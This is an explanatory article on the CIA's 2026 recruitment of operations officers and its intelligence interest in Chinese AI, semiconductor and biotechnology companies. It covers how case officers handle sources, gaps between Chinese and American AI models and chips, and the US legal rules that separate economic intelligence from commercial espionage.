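# The CIA's 2026 recruitment of operations officers and its spying on Chinese AI, chip and biotechnology companies

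## What the CIA announced and who its operations officers are

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is the United States' civilian foreign spy agency. On 8 September 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said at the Billington CyberSecurity Summit, a conference in Washington, that the CIA was taking on its largest class of Directorate of Operations officers in 20 years. The directorate recruits and runs human spies. Ellis also said that competition with China calls for different intelligence targets because much of the important information is now in the private sector. According to news reports of his remarks, the industries are artificial intelligence (AI), semiconductors and biotechnology.

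Ellis is a lawyer and a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, the US government's eavesdropping service. He took office in February 2025, according to the CIA (2025) notice of his swearing-in. He reports to the director, John Ratcliffe, a former congressman who describes China as the agency's top intelligence priority, as CBS News reported in *CIA releases new video aiming to recruit Chinese military officers*.

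### What Ellis said

MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, published the fullest account of the speech. "China has leverage over the United States that wasn't present before," Ellis said, so the CIA "has to respond differently". MeriTalk paraphrases Ellis as saying that the contest requires different expertise and targets because so much of the relevant information is outside government and military systems. AI adds urgency, since cyberattacks that recently took hundreds of hours of manual labor now take hours or minutes, according to Ellis.

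The CIA wants more people who know science and technology, though a technical degree is not required. It was meeting all its hiring goals for the fiscal year, which ends on 30 September. It was also hiring "its largest class of Directorate of Operations officers in 20 years". Looking five years ahead, Ellis wanted "an elite workforce", "a minimal workforce" and one with "more technical background than it has today".

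The CIA could hire a record class with only a "minimal" change in the size of its workforce if it loses as many officers as it hires, or cuts other jobs. In a speech on 9 April, Ellis had hinted at where some savings might come from. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that he expected AI "coworkers" to help analysts with basic tasks, and CIA employees eventually to run teams of AI agents (programs that carry out work with little supervision). Desk work looks easier to reduce this way than the recruiting of spies, which depends on personal contact. This is a guess about the CIA's plan, and Ellis's quoted remarks in September neither confirm it nor rule it out.

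Ellis's point about companies drew more attention abroad than the hiring did. According to Νιάκα (2026), in *Η CIA αλλάζει στόχο*, a report on a Greek business site, Ellis treats Chinese companies as legitimate targets, especially in strategic sectors. Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state-run newspaper, describes his point as being that information held by such companies can also count as intelligence for the CIA. It adds that the New York Times called the comments "rare", because US officials have traditionally not discussed such spying so openly. CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) is more cautious, saying only that Ellis implied US agencies were spying on Beijing.

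These versions differ in strength. Calling a company a legitimate target states a policy, but it does not show that the CIA has a source in any particular firm or has found one since the policy changed. All three outlets also paraphrase this part of Ellis's speech, so no single verb is strong evidence of what Ellis said.

The list of sectors was not new either. In May 2025 Ellis told a reporter that the top priority of the CIA's new leadership was China, especially helping US companies keep "a decisive technological advantage" in areas like AI, chips, biotechnology and batteries, according to Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025). In September the CIA said more plainly that Chinese companies themselves hold the information it is after, and added the claim about the class.

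Journalists returned to the remarks in November, which can make them look more recent than they are. On 8 November, *The Pentagon is reportedly ramping up economic warfare and espionage* (Ma, 2026) mentioned them alongside the news that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was investigating reports of a foreign intelligence campaign aimed at its chief executive. Ma dates Ellis's statement to September and links to the New York Times report of 8 September, the day of the speech.

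### Whether the new officers are meant for China

Ellis may well believe that the CIA hired its largest class in 20 years in order to spy on Chinese technology companies, but the accounts of his speech do not report him connecting the two.

MeriTalk reports the class in a passage about technical skills, in the same sentence as the hiring goals. The other outlet that reports it is the magazine of AFCEA, an association for people who work in defense and intelligence technology. AFCEA's *CIA Deputy Director* says that the agency has added "the largest team to its operations directorate in 20 years" as part of a shift toward "more aggressive operations and more technical proficiency". It says the agency is making this shift because adversaries have better surveillance technology, which makes a spy's work harder everywhere. Neither outlet quotes Ellis directly on the size of the class, and "class"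 and "team" are presumably paraphrases of the same statement. *CIA’s Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates* (Otto, 2026) covers hacking and the buying of technology but doesn't mention the class.

Good circumstantial evidence still suggests that many of the recruits will work on China. Ellis discussed China throughout his speech and defined success in the economic competition as giving the president and other policymakers "a decisive intelligence advantage", as AFCEA quotes him. CIA Director Ratcliffe ranks China first. But Ellis also named Russia, Iran and terrorism as lasting concerns, and the recent successes Ratcliffe cited in CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* were support to military operations in Venezuela and Iran. An operations career can also last decades and span several countries, so even a recruit who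 starts on China may spend most of their career on something else.

### Officers and sources

The CIA collects secret information abroad, analyzes it for the president and other policymakers, and carries out covert action, meaning operations to influence events while hiding the US government's role. The Directorate of Analysis reviews everything available on a question, secret or not, and writes assessments. The Directorate of Operations gathers the secrets that only people can supply and carries out covert action. *When the Threat Is Inside the White House*, which draws on an interview with Tom Sylvester, a head of that directorate, describes him as leading thousands of officers who conduct espionage, covert action and paramilitary operations.

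An operations officer, or case officer, is a CIA employee who finds, recruits and handles foreigners who supply secrets. The CIA calls these foreigners sources, assets or agents. People often call both officers and sources spies, but the most important difference here is that officers have training and a US government salary, and sources usually don't. Sources have access to the information through a job, a friendship or a password.

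If the CIA wanted to know what share of a Chinese factory's chips work, an operations officer would probably look for someone who sees the figures, perhaps a production engineer or a supplier, rather than get a job in the factory. The officer would get to know that person, judge whether he or she might cooperate, and eventually ask. If the person agreed, the two would need a safe way to communicate, possibly for years. Boston University's *Careers in Intelligence*, an account of a talk by CIA recruiters, says the work has more to do with relationships of trust than with "Hollywood-style" missions, and that people's motives for handing over secrets vary. *The Langley Files File 014 Transcript*, from the CIA's podcast, says officers take "extensive measures" before a meeting to keep it secret and make sure that both people arrive unobserved, and that the agency accepts a duty to keep the source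 safe.

That duty is heavy because the source faces most of the danger. A Chinese engineer who passes secrets to the CIA breaks Chinese law in the country where he lives. The officer's exposure depends on cover, the false or partial identity the officer works under. Under official cover the officer appears to hold an ordinary government post, often at an embassy, and diplomatic immunity generally means the host country can do no more than expel the officer. But the host country knows whom to watch, and a chip engineer has few innocent reasons to have dinner with an American diplomat. Under nonofficial cover the officer appears to have a private job, in business for example, which gives more natural access to companies but no immunity. Either kind of cover can last for most of a career. Sylvester had been under cover for 33 years when he gave his interview, though the account of it does not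 specify which kind.

Ma cites a Washington Post report that the Pentagon is planning a spying program with "nonofficial cover officers" who pose as executives. The Pentagon denies it. Even if the report is true, the program would belong to the Defense Department, so it is not evidence of where the CIA will place its own recruits.

Counterintelligence is the work of detecting, stopping or exploiting another state's spying, including by catching its officers and sources. China's main civilian service for this is the Ministry of State Security, which also spies abroad, so it resembles the CIA combined with part of the FBI. Companies do counterintelligence too. Anthropic, one of the leading US AI developers, had hired 33 people for such roles in 2026 by mid-November, compared with 14 in all of 2025, according to figures from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *The hottest job in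 AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). OpenAI has hired from the CIA, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

### Other ways of collecting, and how the CIA joins them

Information from a human source is called human intelligence. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and in the United States the National Security Agency does most of that work. The CIA also has its own hackers, who take information from foreign computer systems. Otto describes how analysts compare such material with reports from human sources and with satellite images before anybody acts on it. A source inside a company can also explain what a stolen file means, and officers can use the file to check whether the source is telling the truth.

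Ellis's favorite example in the speech was Operation Absolute Resolve, the US raid of January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He said that CIA cyber operations built the intelligence picture and that special forces seized Maduro within four minutes of landing. Otto points out that Ellis gave no details of methods, systems or sources, and did not explain how the agency found out where Maduro was. The raid and the capture are public facts, but the CIA's part in them is known only from its own account, as will be the case with most successes it might claim inside Chinese companies.

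Economic intelligence is information about foreign economies and companies that a government collects for its own use. Commercial espionage means stealing business secrets to give one's own companies an advantage. The difference is what the government does with the information, so the same stolen document could serve either purpose.

The CIA's mission centers bring together operations, analysis and technology specialists to work on one country or subject. Director William Burns set up the China Mission Center in 2021, as Michigan Public's *As U.S. spies look to the future, one target stands out* (2021) reported, and Global Times describes it as the only one devoted to a single country. In 2026 the agency raised its Center for Cyber Intelligence to the rank of mission center, which Ellis said had helped "to better align resources around that mission". Officers belong to a directorate by profession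 and work on particular problems in mission centers, so the size of a Directorate of Operations class is a poor guide to how many people the China Mission Center will get.

### What the CIA has not disclosed

The CIA keeps its staff numbers secret, and Ellis made a comparison without giving the figures behind it. The missing figures could change what the announcement means.

- **The number of recruits.** Ellis gave neither the size of the class nor the hiring goals the agency was meeting. An agency can meet a modest goal as easily as an ambitious one.
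- **The share assigned to China.** He did not break the class down by country or mission center, or say how many of the recruits speak Chinese or have a technical background.
- **The cost.** Global Times mentions reports that the CIA's budget for China work has doubled in recent years, but a doubling from an unknown base gives no amount, and none of it bears on this class in particular.
- **How the agency counted "largest".** The class could mean one group that trains together or everybody who joined in the fiscal year. It could cover only operations officers in the strict sense or also the directorate's other staff, such as paramilitary officers and the specialists who pick out people worth recruiting. Nor is it clear whether the count includes employees who moved over from elsewhere in the CIA.

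The 20-year span goes back to about 2006, when the agency was expanding after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so some class around then was probably at least as big. This does not show whether the directorate as a whole is larger now than it was then, since that also depends on how many officers have left.

Ellis had reasons to present the hiring favorably. Global Times argues that he spoke bluntly to show US policymakers that the CIA still has plenty to do, and that a broader definition of threats brings the agency more money. The newspaper has an obvious interest in belittling the CIA, but agencies do compete for budgets, and a record class sounds impressive in a public speech. The House and Senate intelligence committees can check the claim of a record class against classified personnel and budget figures that the public cannot see.

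## Why the CIA wants information held by Chinese companies

Ellis never set out his case as a formal argument, but his September speech and an interview he gave in May 2025 fit together into one:

1. The contest with China is mainly economic and technological.
2. Whoever has the better technology will win it.
3. Companies hold many of the facts that show who has the better technology.
4. Chinese companies are therefore proper targets for US intelligence.

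Each premise is partly true. The conclusion also depends on an unstated view of what makes a company a legitimate target for spying, and the CIA and its Chinese critics disagree mainly about this.

### How well the argument holds up

In the 2025 interview Ellis said that China, unlike the Soviet Union, challenges the United States mainly in the economy, technology and ideology, according to The Express Tribune's *CIA sounds alarm over China’s tech rise*. The contrast is fair, because Americans bought little from the Soviet Union, while American factories and pharmacies now depend on Chinese goods. That dependence is presumably what Ellis meant by China's "leverage". The previous administration held much the same view. William Burns, then CIA director, called technology "the main arena for competition with China" in a radio interview, KALW's *CIA Dir. Bill Burns on China, the Trump transition,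 and what's next* (2025).

Still, calling the contest "mainly" economic may go too far. In 2021, as Michigan Public reported, US intelligence wanted to know what China's leader, Xi Jinping, was thinking about Taiwan, and a Chinese hypersonic missile test seemed to have caught the United States by surprise. A war over Taiwan would matter more than any market share, and the people who would know about it beforehand are officials and soldiers. Ellis seems to have included the military side, since China's Commerce Ministry took him to be alleging both military and economic threats, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). His case works just as well if the contest is only partly economic. But his description of China to Axios as "the existential threat to American security" looks overstated, since losing the lead in batteries would be costly but the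 United States would survive it.

The claim about superior technology is weaker. Ellis said that the outcome of the competition "will be dictated by who has the superior technology". But in MeriTalk's account the remark directly follows a passage on AI in cyberattacks and cyber defense, so he may have meant only the competition between hackers and defenders. As a claim about whole economies, it leaves out other sources of advantage. China's 2025 restrictions on rare earth exports hurt foreign manufacturers because China does most of the world's refining, which is not a new technology. A company can also win customers with a slightly worse product that is cheap or free. The Chinese AI developer Moonshot AI gave away its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 to spread it far beyond the company's own computers (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

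*Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2* (2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that national power depends on relative strength in industries that give a country leverage over its adversaries and limit their leverage over it. By that standard, the CIA should care as much about the only maker of an irreplaceable chemical as about a famous AI laboratory.

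According to Νιάκα, Ellis said that important information about these technologies is held by China's private sector or by organizations very close to it. This is almost self-evident for engineering and production, because the people who run a factory know the most about it. It is much less true of intentions, because the Communist Party and the army decide whether to cut off an export or put an AI model into a weapon, and a company may be among the last to hear. Some facts about Chinese companies are also available outside China. For example, a Dutch or Japanese maker of chip equipment knows which machines it has sold to Chinese factories, and the US government can ask for that information instead of stealing it.

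Coverage of Ellis's speech gives two reasons why holding decisive facts might make Chinese companies fair targets. Νιάκα reports that US officials see the line between state and business as much more blurred in China than in the United States. That reason would cover a company that works for the army or takes orders from the party, but not an ordinary furniture exporter. Global Times attributes a broader reason to Ellis, that information held by companies counts as intelligence because the competition is economic. That could cover the furniture exporter too. Whether US law allows spying for either reason is a separate question.

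### A shift that began in 2021

Ellis's speech about companies continued a change that the CIA had started five years earlier, under a Democratic president, when it took on economic competition as a subject. In February 2021, before he became director, Burns told the Senate Intelligence Committee in a *Statement for the Record* that technology was a priority "intimately connected to competition with China". That October, alongside the China Mission Center, he created a Transnational and Technology Mission Center to cover new technologies, economic security, climate change and global health, which the CIA (2021) described as issues "critical to US competitiveness".

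The CIA meant the China center to increase its attention to China and to coordinate the several parts of the agency that already worked on the country. David Cohen, then deputy director, said the agency would devote more resources to China, its parts would work together more closely, and Burns would hold a weekly meeting only about China, Michigan Public reported. Some critics worried that constant warnings about China would worsen relations and draw attention away from Russia, Iran and North Korea. Cohen replied that the CIA was not "the China Intelligence Agency". Russia invaded Ukraine a few months later, which suggests that the worry about other countries was reasonable, although US intelligence did foresee the invasion.

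In January 2024 Burns wrote that the CIA had more than doubled the share of its budget focused on China in two years, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. A year later he told the radio interviewer that the China budget had tripled and made up about 20% of the total, so the doubling that Global Times mentions is out of date. If the CIA's total budget stayed the same while the China budget tripled, China's share started at about 7%; if the total grew, it started somewhat higher. Either way, this is a large shift for a government agency in four years. Burns gave no dollar figure and did not say how much of the money went toward spying on companies.

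In *China's Thickening Information Fog*, an article in the CIA's journal, Victor (2024) calls China a "hard target" and warns that Beijing has redoubled its efforts to keep information from potential adversaries. This makes human sources harder to find but probably more valuable, since analysts may need an insider to tell them what they once read in a public database.

In his Axios interview, about three months after he took office, Ellis named the three industries from his later speech, as well as batteries and, according to The Express Tribune, quantum computing. He also wanted much more emphasis on drug cartels. He already thought that Cold War methods of human spying were getting harder to use and that the agency needed more science graduates. He called the coming staff cuts "an opportunity in some ways" to reshape the workforce.

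The most awkward part of the interview is the stated aim of helping US companies keep their lead. By September 2026 he was talking about an intelligence advantage for policymakers. A government can pursue both aims, because it can help its companies by warning them about theft or tightening export controls, without giving them stolen documents. But a Chinese reader of the 2025 wording could reasonably suspect commercial espionage, and the later wording is easier to defend.

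Ratcliffe elevated the Center for Cyber Intelligence in October 2025, according to The Record's *CIA director quietly elevated agency’s cyber espionage division*. In April 2026, Ellis said the CIA had doubled its technology-related foreign intelligence reporting. According to Defense One, these reports cover how adversaries such as China use AI and other technologies, and can include findings on semiconductors, cloud computing and research.

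The doubling is the closest thing to a measured result that the CIA has offered, but it is poor evidence that the agency has learned anything. Defense One gives no starting number or period for it. The CIA's reports cover several countries, and some of the material may come from hacking or foreign partners instead of the agency's own sources. The count also measures activity rather than value. One accurate report on a Chinese factory's output could be worth more to a president than a hundred on matters the trade press has already covered. The doubling is still good evidence that the CIA has moved people and effort toward technology.

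### Artificial intelligence

American AI developers are a few months ahead of Chinese ones. On 5 December 2026, Ratcliffe said it was helpful that suspected Chinese theft of Nvidia's secrets had come to light while the United States was ahead in AI models, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Director Confirms Alice Huang’s Chinese Spy Ties* (2026).

Anyone can estimate the size of the lead without spying, because the best-known Chinese models are open-weight. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and test the models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the scores of such models on an index built from many tests and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first scored as high. On 3 December the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score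 of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led with 368.

The size of the gap depends on the date and the task. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and customers had already had access to the model through Moonshot's own service for 12 days. On a second index from the same testing company, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Epoch AI, a research group, put the average gap between open-weight and closed models since January 2026 at four months.

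The gap is wider in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them level with closed models released four to seven months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months in October 2026. A fair summary of the overall gap would be two to seven months, and shrinking on at least some tasks.

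The CIA can find out what Kimi K3.1 Pro can do by downloading it, so it needs insiders only for other kinds of information. A source in an AI company would be much better placed to supply some of that information than the rest.

**Unreleased models.** Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Release dates depend on companies' decisions as well as their models' abilities. Suppose a Chinese model comes out three months after an equally good American one. If the American company tested its model for four months before release and the Chinese company for one, the real gap is six months. If the Chinese company tested for longer, it may be level or ahead. A government that wants warning of a sudden Chinese lead needs to know what the developers are using internally, and only a few hundred employees may know that.

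**Training compute** is the number of calculations that go into training a model. The US government tries to limit how much Chinese developers have by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. If the developers match American models with far fewer calculations, the restrictions achieve less than their designers hoped. If they use as many calculations as the Americans, they must be getting the chips somewhere. Outsiders can estimate training compute when a company publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, and they can look for signs of a chip shortage. Three days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, Krywko reports. But that shows only that Moonshot lacked chips to serve a sudden crowd of customers. An engineer who schedules its training jobs would know whether it had plenty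 set aside for training.

**Military use.** A source in an AI company may be of little help in learning how the Chinese army uses the company's models. An army unit can download open weights like anyone else and has no reason to tell the developer. The company would know about a contract to adapt the model, or about officers who ask for technical support. Otherwise, the people who know are in the army and its contractors, which are traditional targets for the CIA.

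**Safety practice.** Outsiders can also see some of a company's safety practice. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Testers cannot tell from the model whether its developer, Z.ai, knew this before the release, who could have delayed the release, or how well the company guards its unreleased models. Minutes of a meeting would be better evidence on such questions than more tests.

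### Chips

The gap between Chinese and American chipmakers is harder to measure because outsiders can't test the factories directly. They can take apart finished chips, which is how they learned in 2023 that Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, was making a "7-nanometer" generation chip for a Huawei phone. The Taiwanese company TSMC had started volume production of that generation in 2018. America's lead depends largely on Taiwanese manufacturing, because Nvidia and most other American chip designers have their best chips made by TSMC.

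The five-year figure is old, and Chinese factories have improved since. In late 2026, Chinese chip manufacturing probably still lags by years, while Chinese AI models lag by months. Manufacturing lags partly because China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government does not let it sell them to China. AI developers can lag less because they can make up for worse chips by using more of them, training more efficiently, or renting or smuggling foreign ones.

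The number of good AI chips China can make therefore matters at least as much to the US government as the quality of its best chip. That number depends heavily on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once.

A hypothetical Chinese factory processes 20,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 large AI chips, so it makes 1.2 million chips a month, including defective ones. The number that work doubles from 360,000 at a yield of 30% to 720,000 at 60%. Analysts could roughly estimate the number of wafers from the size of the building and the machines in it, and could buy a chip to measure its size. Satellite images don't show the yield, but every senior engineer in the factory knows it.

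If a Chinese company wanted to fill a data center with 700,000 of these chips, the factory could make enough in a month at the higher yield but would need about two months at the lower one. Over a year, the difference comes to 4.3 million chips. An official deciding whether to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment would want to know which yield the factory actually gets.

Yield is sometimes less decisive than the example suggests. AI chips also need fast memory and a difficult packaging step. If the company can get memory for only 300,000 chips a month, raising the yield from 30% to 60% saves money but doesn't increase the supply of chips, and the CIA would have done better to find a source at the memory supplier. A factory can also switch off the faulty parts of a chip and sell it as a slower model, so the yield depends on which chips are counted as working. Managers who have promised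 the government results in return for subsidies have reason to exaggerate the yield, and a source who has seen only their slides would pass the exaggeration on, so the CIA would want the test data.

There are similar questions about equipment: which Chinese machines can replace foreign ones in daily production, which exist only as prototypes, and how long a factory can keep its imported machines running without the manufacturer's engineers and spare parts. Announcements and patents show what Chinese toolmakers are attempting, but the factory's maintenance staff know how often the machines break down. Foreign suppliers know some of this too, at least up to the date they had to stop servicing the equipment.

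The best source on smuggled chips might not work for a technology company. Nvidia can identify a shipment's first buyer, but the chips may then pass through a reseller in a third country and a second company set up to smuggle them. Freight agents, resellers and data-center staff each see part of the route. Knowing how many chips are smuggled would help the US government judge whether its export controls need better policing or, if the number is very large, are not working. Stopping a particular shipment would require more detail, including names and dates.

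### Biotechnology

Biotechnology gets the least attention of Ellis's three industries, though Washington already regards it as a field of rivalry with China. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, listed it with AI, quantum technology and batteries in its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The commission warned that rapid Chinese progress in such fields threatens US economic and military leadership, but added that China faces serious obstacles, including a weak economy and waste in its state-directed innovation system.

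A government would first want to know about dual-use research, which could serve either medicine or weapons. A laboratory that studies how a virus spreads between animals may be preparing a vaccine, but the same skills could help make the virus more dangerous. Scientific papers, patents and clinical trial records reveal a good deal about what Chinese companies can do, but much less about unpublished experiments, accidents or who is paying for the work.

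A project's purpose is the hardest part to establish. Most of the equipment and many of the methods are the same whether or not the project is benign, so a photograph of a laboratory reveals little about its purpose. Even a scientist on the project may believe that it is about vaccines when the official who commissioned it intends something else. A company source could report that a military institute had ordered the work and forbidden publication, which would be suspicious, but armies also pay for vaccines. The CIA would need to compare the report with information from the military side before telling a president that China was developing a weapon.

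A disruption to the drug supply is a more ordinary problem and perhaps a more likely one. American patients rely on many cheap medicines whose ingredients come from China, sometimes by way of factories in India. US import records show where a finished drug came from, but its critical ingredient may have been made elsewhere. The manufacturers know who supplies them, how much stock they hold and how quickly they could switch suppliers. If China halted exports, those facts would determine whether American hospitals ran short of an antibiotic after three weeks or after a year.

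But US regulators can demand a lot of this from companies that sell drugs in the United States, and should try that before anyone risks a source's freedom. They cannot demand a Chinese government plan to restrict exports, which would be in a ministry. A drug company might get early signs of the plan, such as an official asking how much of its output goes to America. The technology for making the drugs is often decades old, so drug supply also counts against Ellis's idea that the better technology decides everything.

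### Whether any successful Chinese industry becomes a threat

The main Chinese objection comes from Global Times, which argues that by Ellis's logic, the United States can treat anything in which China becomes competitive as a matter of national security and so as worth spying on. China's Commerce Ministry made a similar argument in Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就美国中情局高官公开表示对中国开展间谍活动答记者问* (2026). It said that economic competition is normal business, that companies gain a lead through technology, talent and innovation, and that the United States now treats competition alone as enough to justify espionage.

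Both are organs of a state that itself spies on foreign companies, but their objection is still a good one against the argument as the press reported it. If economic competition is enough to justify collecting economic information, the argument has no clear limit. The lists of technologies vary. Batteries were on Ellis's list in 2025 but do not appear in the reports of his September speech, while ITIF's examples of industries that matter to national power include machine tools and aerospace. ITIF also wants the United States to go well beyond understanding Chinese companies. Its 2026 report has chapters on limiting their access to knowledge and finance and on contesting their position in other countries' markets. A Chinese executive who reads it will find it hard to believe that American interest in the company's figures is purely defensive.

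A second Global Times commentary, *美国情报头子叫嚣强化对华谍报，反而暴露一件事* (申, 2026), repeats the newspaper's charge that the CIA is after resources and adds that its choice of companies shows it has failed to penetrate the Chinese state. A wish for resources has no bearing on whether a chip factory's yield is worth knowing. The claim of failure is a guess, since an agency might turn to companies because it had lost its government sources or because it wanted to know about chips, even if it still had plenty of those sources.

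The best reply to the objection is to stop using competitiveness as the test. The CIA could instead look for facts that would change a particular government decision about defense, export controls or essential supplies, and ignore the rest. Chip yields would qualify, since officials need them to judge whether export controls work. A battery maker's price list normally would not, even if the company had driven many American competitors out of business. A badly run factory with no foreign customers would qualify if it supplied the army. Ellis came close to this test when he defined success as an advantage for policymakers. He has not said in public which Chinese companies or kinds of information are off limits, and until a US official does, the Chinese have some reason to assume that none are.

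US officials tend to reply differently, saying that Beijing erased the line between business and security first. Anna Puglisi, a former US intelligence official who worked on China, said in her *Testimony Before the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee* that Beijing sees technology as a national asset and development as a zero-sum game, and believes that state support for AI and biotechnology gives China an advantage. This is a good reason to look closely at companies with ties to the state, but it doesn't justify spying on every company that a government supports. The US government also subsidizes chip factories, and in 2025 it bought about a tenth of Intel, so the same argument would allow China to spy on Intel.

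US officials are alarmed by the suspected theft of Nvidia's secrets, yet they want the equivalent secrets of a Chinese chip designer. They can't consistently object to all spying on companies, but they can object to how China uses the information if Chinese intelligence gives the designs to Nvidia's Chinese competitors while the CIA shares what it learns only with officials.

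## What US law allows when the target is a company

US law lets the CIA spy on almost any Chinese company, even a furniture exporter with no ties to the Chinese military or Communist Party. The law is stricter about the reasons for taking a company's secrets, but the published rules on those reasons apply to interception and hacking, and none of them clearly applies to an engineer who hands a file to a CIA officer.

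### Economic intelligence and commercial espionage

The United States has long said that it collects economic intelligence but does not engage in commercial espionage. If the CIA learned that a Chinese battery maker was about to go bankrupt and told the Treasury, that would be economic intelligence. Telling an American battery maker, which could then go after the Chinese company's customers, would be commercial espionage.

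James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, gave the standard version of this position on 8 September 2013. Business Insider's *INTELLIGENCE CHIEF* (2013) reports that he was responding to allegations that US agencies had stolen industrial secrets. The National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly hacked a Brazilian state oil company. Millen's *Uncle Sam's Economic Espionage* quotes Clapper's denial that the agencies used "our foreign intelligence capabilities to steal the trade secrets of foreign companies" for American ones. The denial covers human sources, since they are one of those capabilities. But Clapper was describing what the agencies do, not a rule that binds them. He was also less credible than usual that year, because he had just apologized for a false answer to the Senate about phone records.

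There are practical reasons for the policy. American companies own many of the world's most valuable secrets, so they would lose a lot if every government stole for its own companies. The US government would also have to decide which companies get a stolen chip design. If the CIA gave it to Intel, Micron would object to being left out. Every engineer who read the design could also expose the source.

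American companies can still benefit from economic intelligence. In 2000 James Woolsey, a former CIA director, wrote that the United States had spied on European companies because they bribed foreign officials to win contracts. When it caught one, he wrote, it complained to the government whose officials took the bribes and told the American bidders nothing. An American bidder could still win the contract. In *The Precise (and Narrow) Limits On U.S. Economic Espionage* (2015), Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, states that the United States engages in economic espionage and considers the limits on it narrow.

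### Which companies the CIA may spy on

In the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2023), Congress defines foreign intelligence as information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organizations or persons, or about international terrorism. A copy of the Code checked for updates in February 2026 has the same wording. A Chinese chip factory is a foreign organization and its yield is one of its capabilities, and the same is true of a Chinese furniture exporter and its delivery times. The company doesn't have to belong to the state, threaten anybody or make anything of military use. US officials therefore don't have to argue that Chinese business and the Chinese state are hard to tell apart to make a company a lawful target, though they may find that argument politically useful.

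*Executive Order 12333*, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, is the main presidential charter for US spying. George W. Bush amended it heavily in 2008, and that version still seems to be in force. It directs intelligence agencies to inform the president's decisions on "foreign, defense, and economic policies", and it directs the CIA to collect foreign intelligence, "including through clandestine means". It contains no rule on trade secrets or competitive advantage.

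Most of the order's limits protect "United States persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, and companies incorporated in the United States that no foreign government directs and controls. The CIA needs no special procedure to collect information on a private chip designer in Shanghai. But if the designer has a subsidiary incorporated in California, the subsidiary is normally a US person, and the CIA must follow procedures approved by the attorney general to collect information on it. Those procedures still permit the CIA to collect foreign intelligence about companies. An engineer in Shanghai with an American green card has similar protection, if the CIA knows about the card.

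The order also treats sabotage differently from the theft of information. Secretly ruining a factory's output to weaken China's economy would be covert action, which needs the president's approval. Operations meant mainly to acquire intelligence are not covert action, so the CIA can read the same factory's test data without that approval.

### The trade-secret rules

Barack Obama put the traditional policy in writing in January 2014, after Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked large numbers of NSA documents. The White House's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (2014), better known as Presidential Policy Directive 28, let agencies collect foreign trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States and friendly countries, not to give US companies a competitive advantage. A footnote added that some economic purposes, such as identifying trade or sanctions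 violations, did not count as competitive advantage.

The clause was one of a list of principles for signals intelligence, though it does not contain the word "signals" and, read alone, looks like a rule for all spying. It is no longer in force. In October 2022 Joe Biden revoked all of the directive except two sections and a classified annex, in the White House's *Partial Revocation of Presidential Policy Directive 28* (2022). The trade-secret clause was not in either of those sections. One of them covers how officials review priorities for signals intelligence, and it exempts eavesdropping in support of human intelligence operations.

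Biden replaced the clause on the same day with Executive Order 14086, *Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022). Like the old clause, the order bars agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give US companies a commercial advantage, and lets them collect such secrets only to protect national security. It drops the footnote about trade violations but still gives agencies a lot of latitude, because it defines national security broadly. It takes the definition from the rules on classified information, where the term means the national defense or foreign relations of the United States.

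The 2022 order also lists twelve legitimate objectives for signals intelligence. A company that acts for the Chinese government easily fits the first, and one that could threaten US security fits the second. The furniture exporter doesn't really fit any of them, so the NSA would have trouble justifying intercepting its email, though the CIA could lawfully recruit its sales manager. The president can add objectives, and can keep them secret if publishing them would endanger national security.

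The 2022 order is probably still in force in late 2026. Trump could revoke it on his own, but the European Union lets companies send personal data to the United States partly because of the order's privacy safeguards, so an open revocation would have alarmed American and European businesses. A change in how the agencies apply the order would be much harder to notice, because agency heads may issue classified guidance on its scope.

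The third rule is a promise between the US and Chinese governments. *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (White House, 2015) records Obama and Xi announcing it in September 2015. In the full text, published by China Daily (2015), each government promises not to conduct or knowingly support "cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the intent of giving companies a competitive advantage. The promise does not cover ordinary burglary or hacking meant only to inform officials. Xi's summary, as interpreted, left out the condition about intent and renounced all online theft of intellectual property. American hackers who took a Chinese battery formula for the Pentagon's use would comply with the written text but break the promise as Xi described it.

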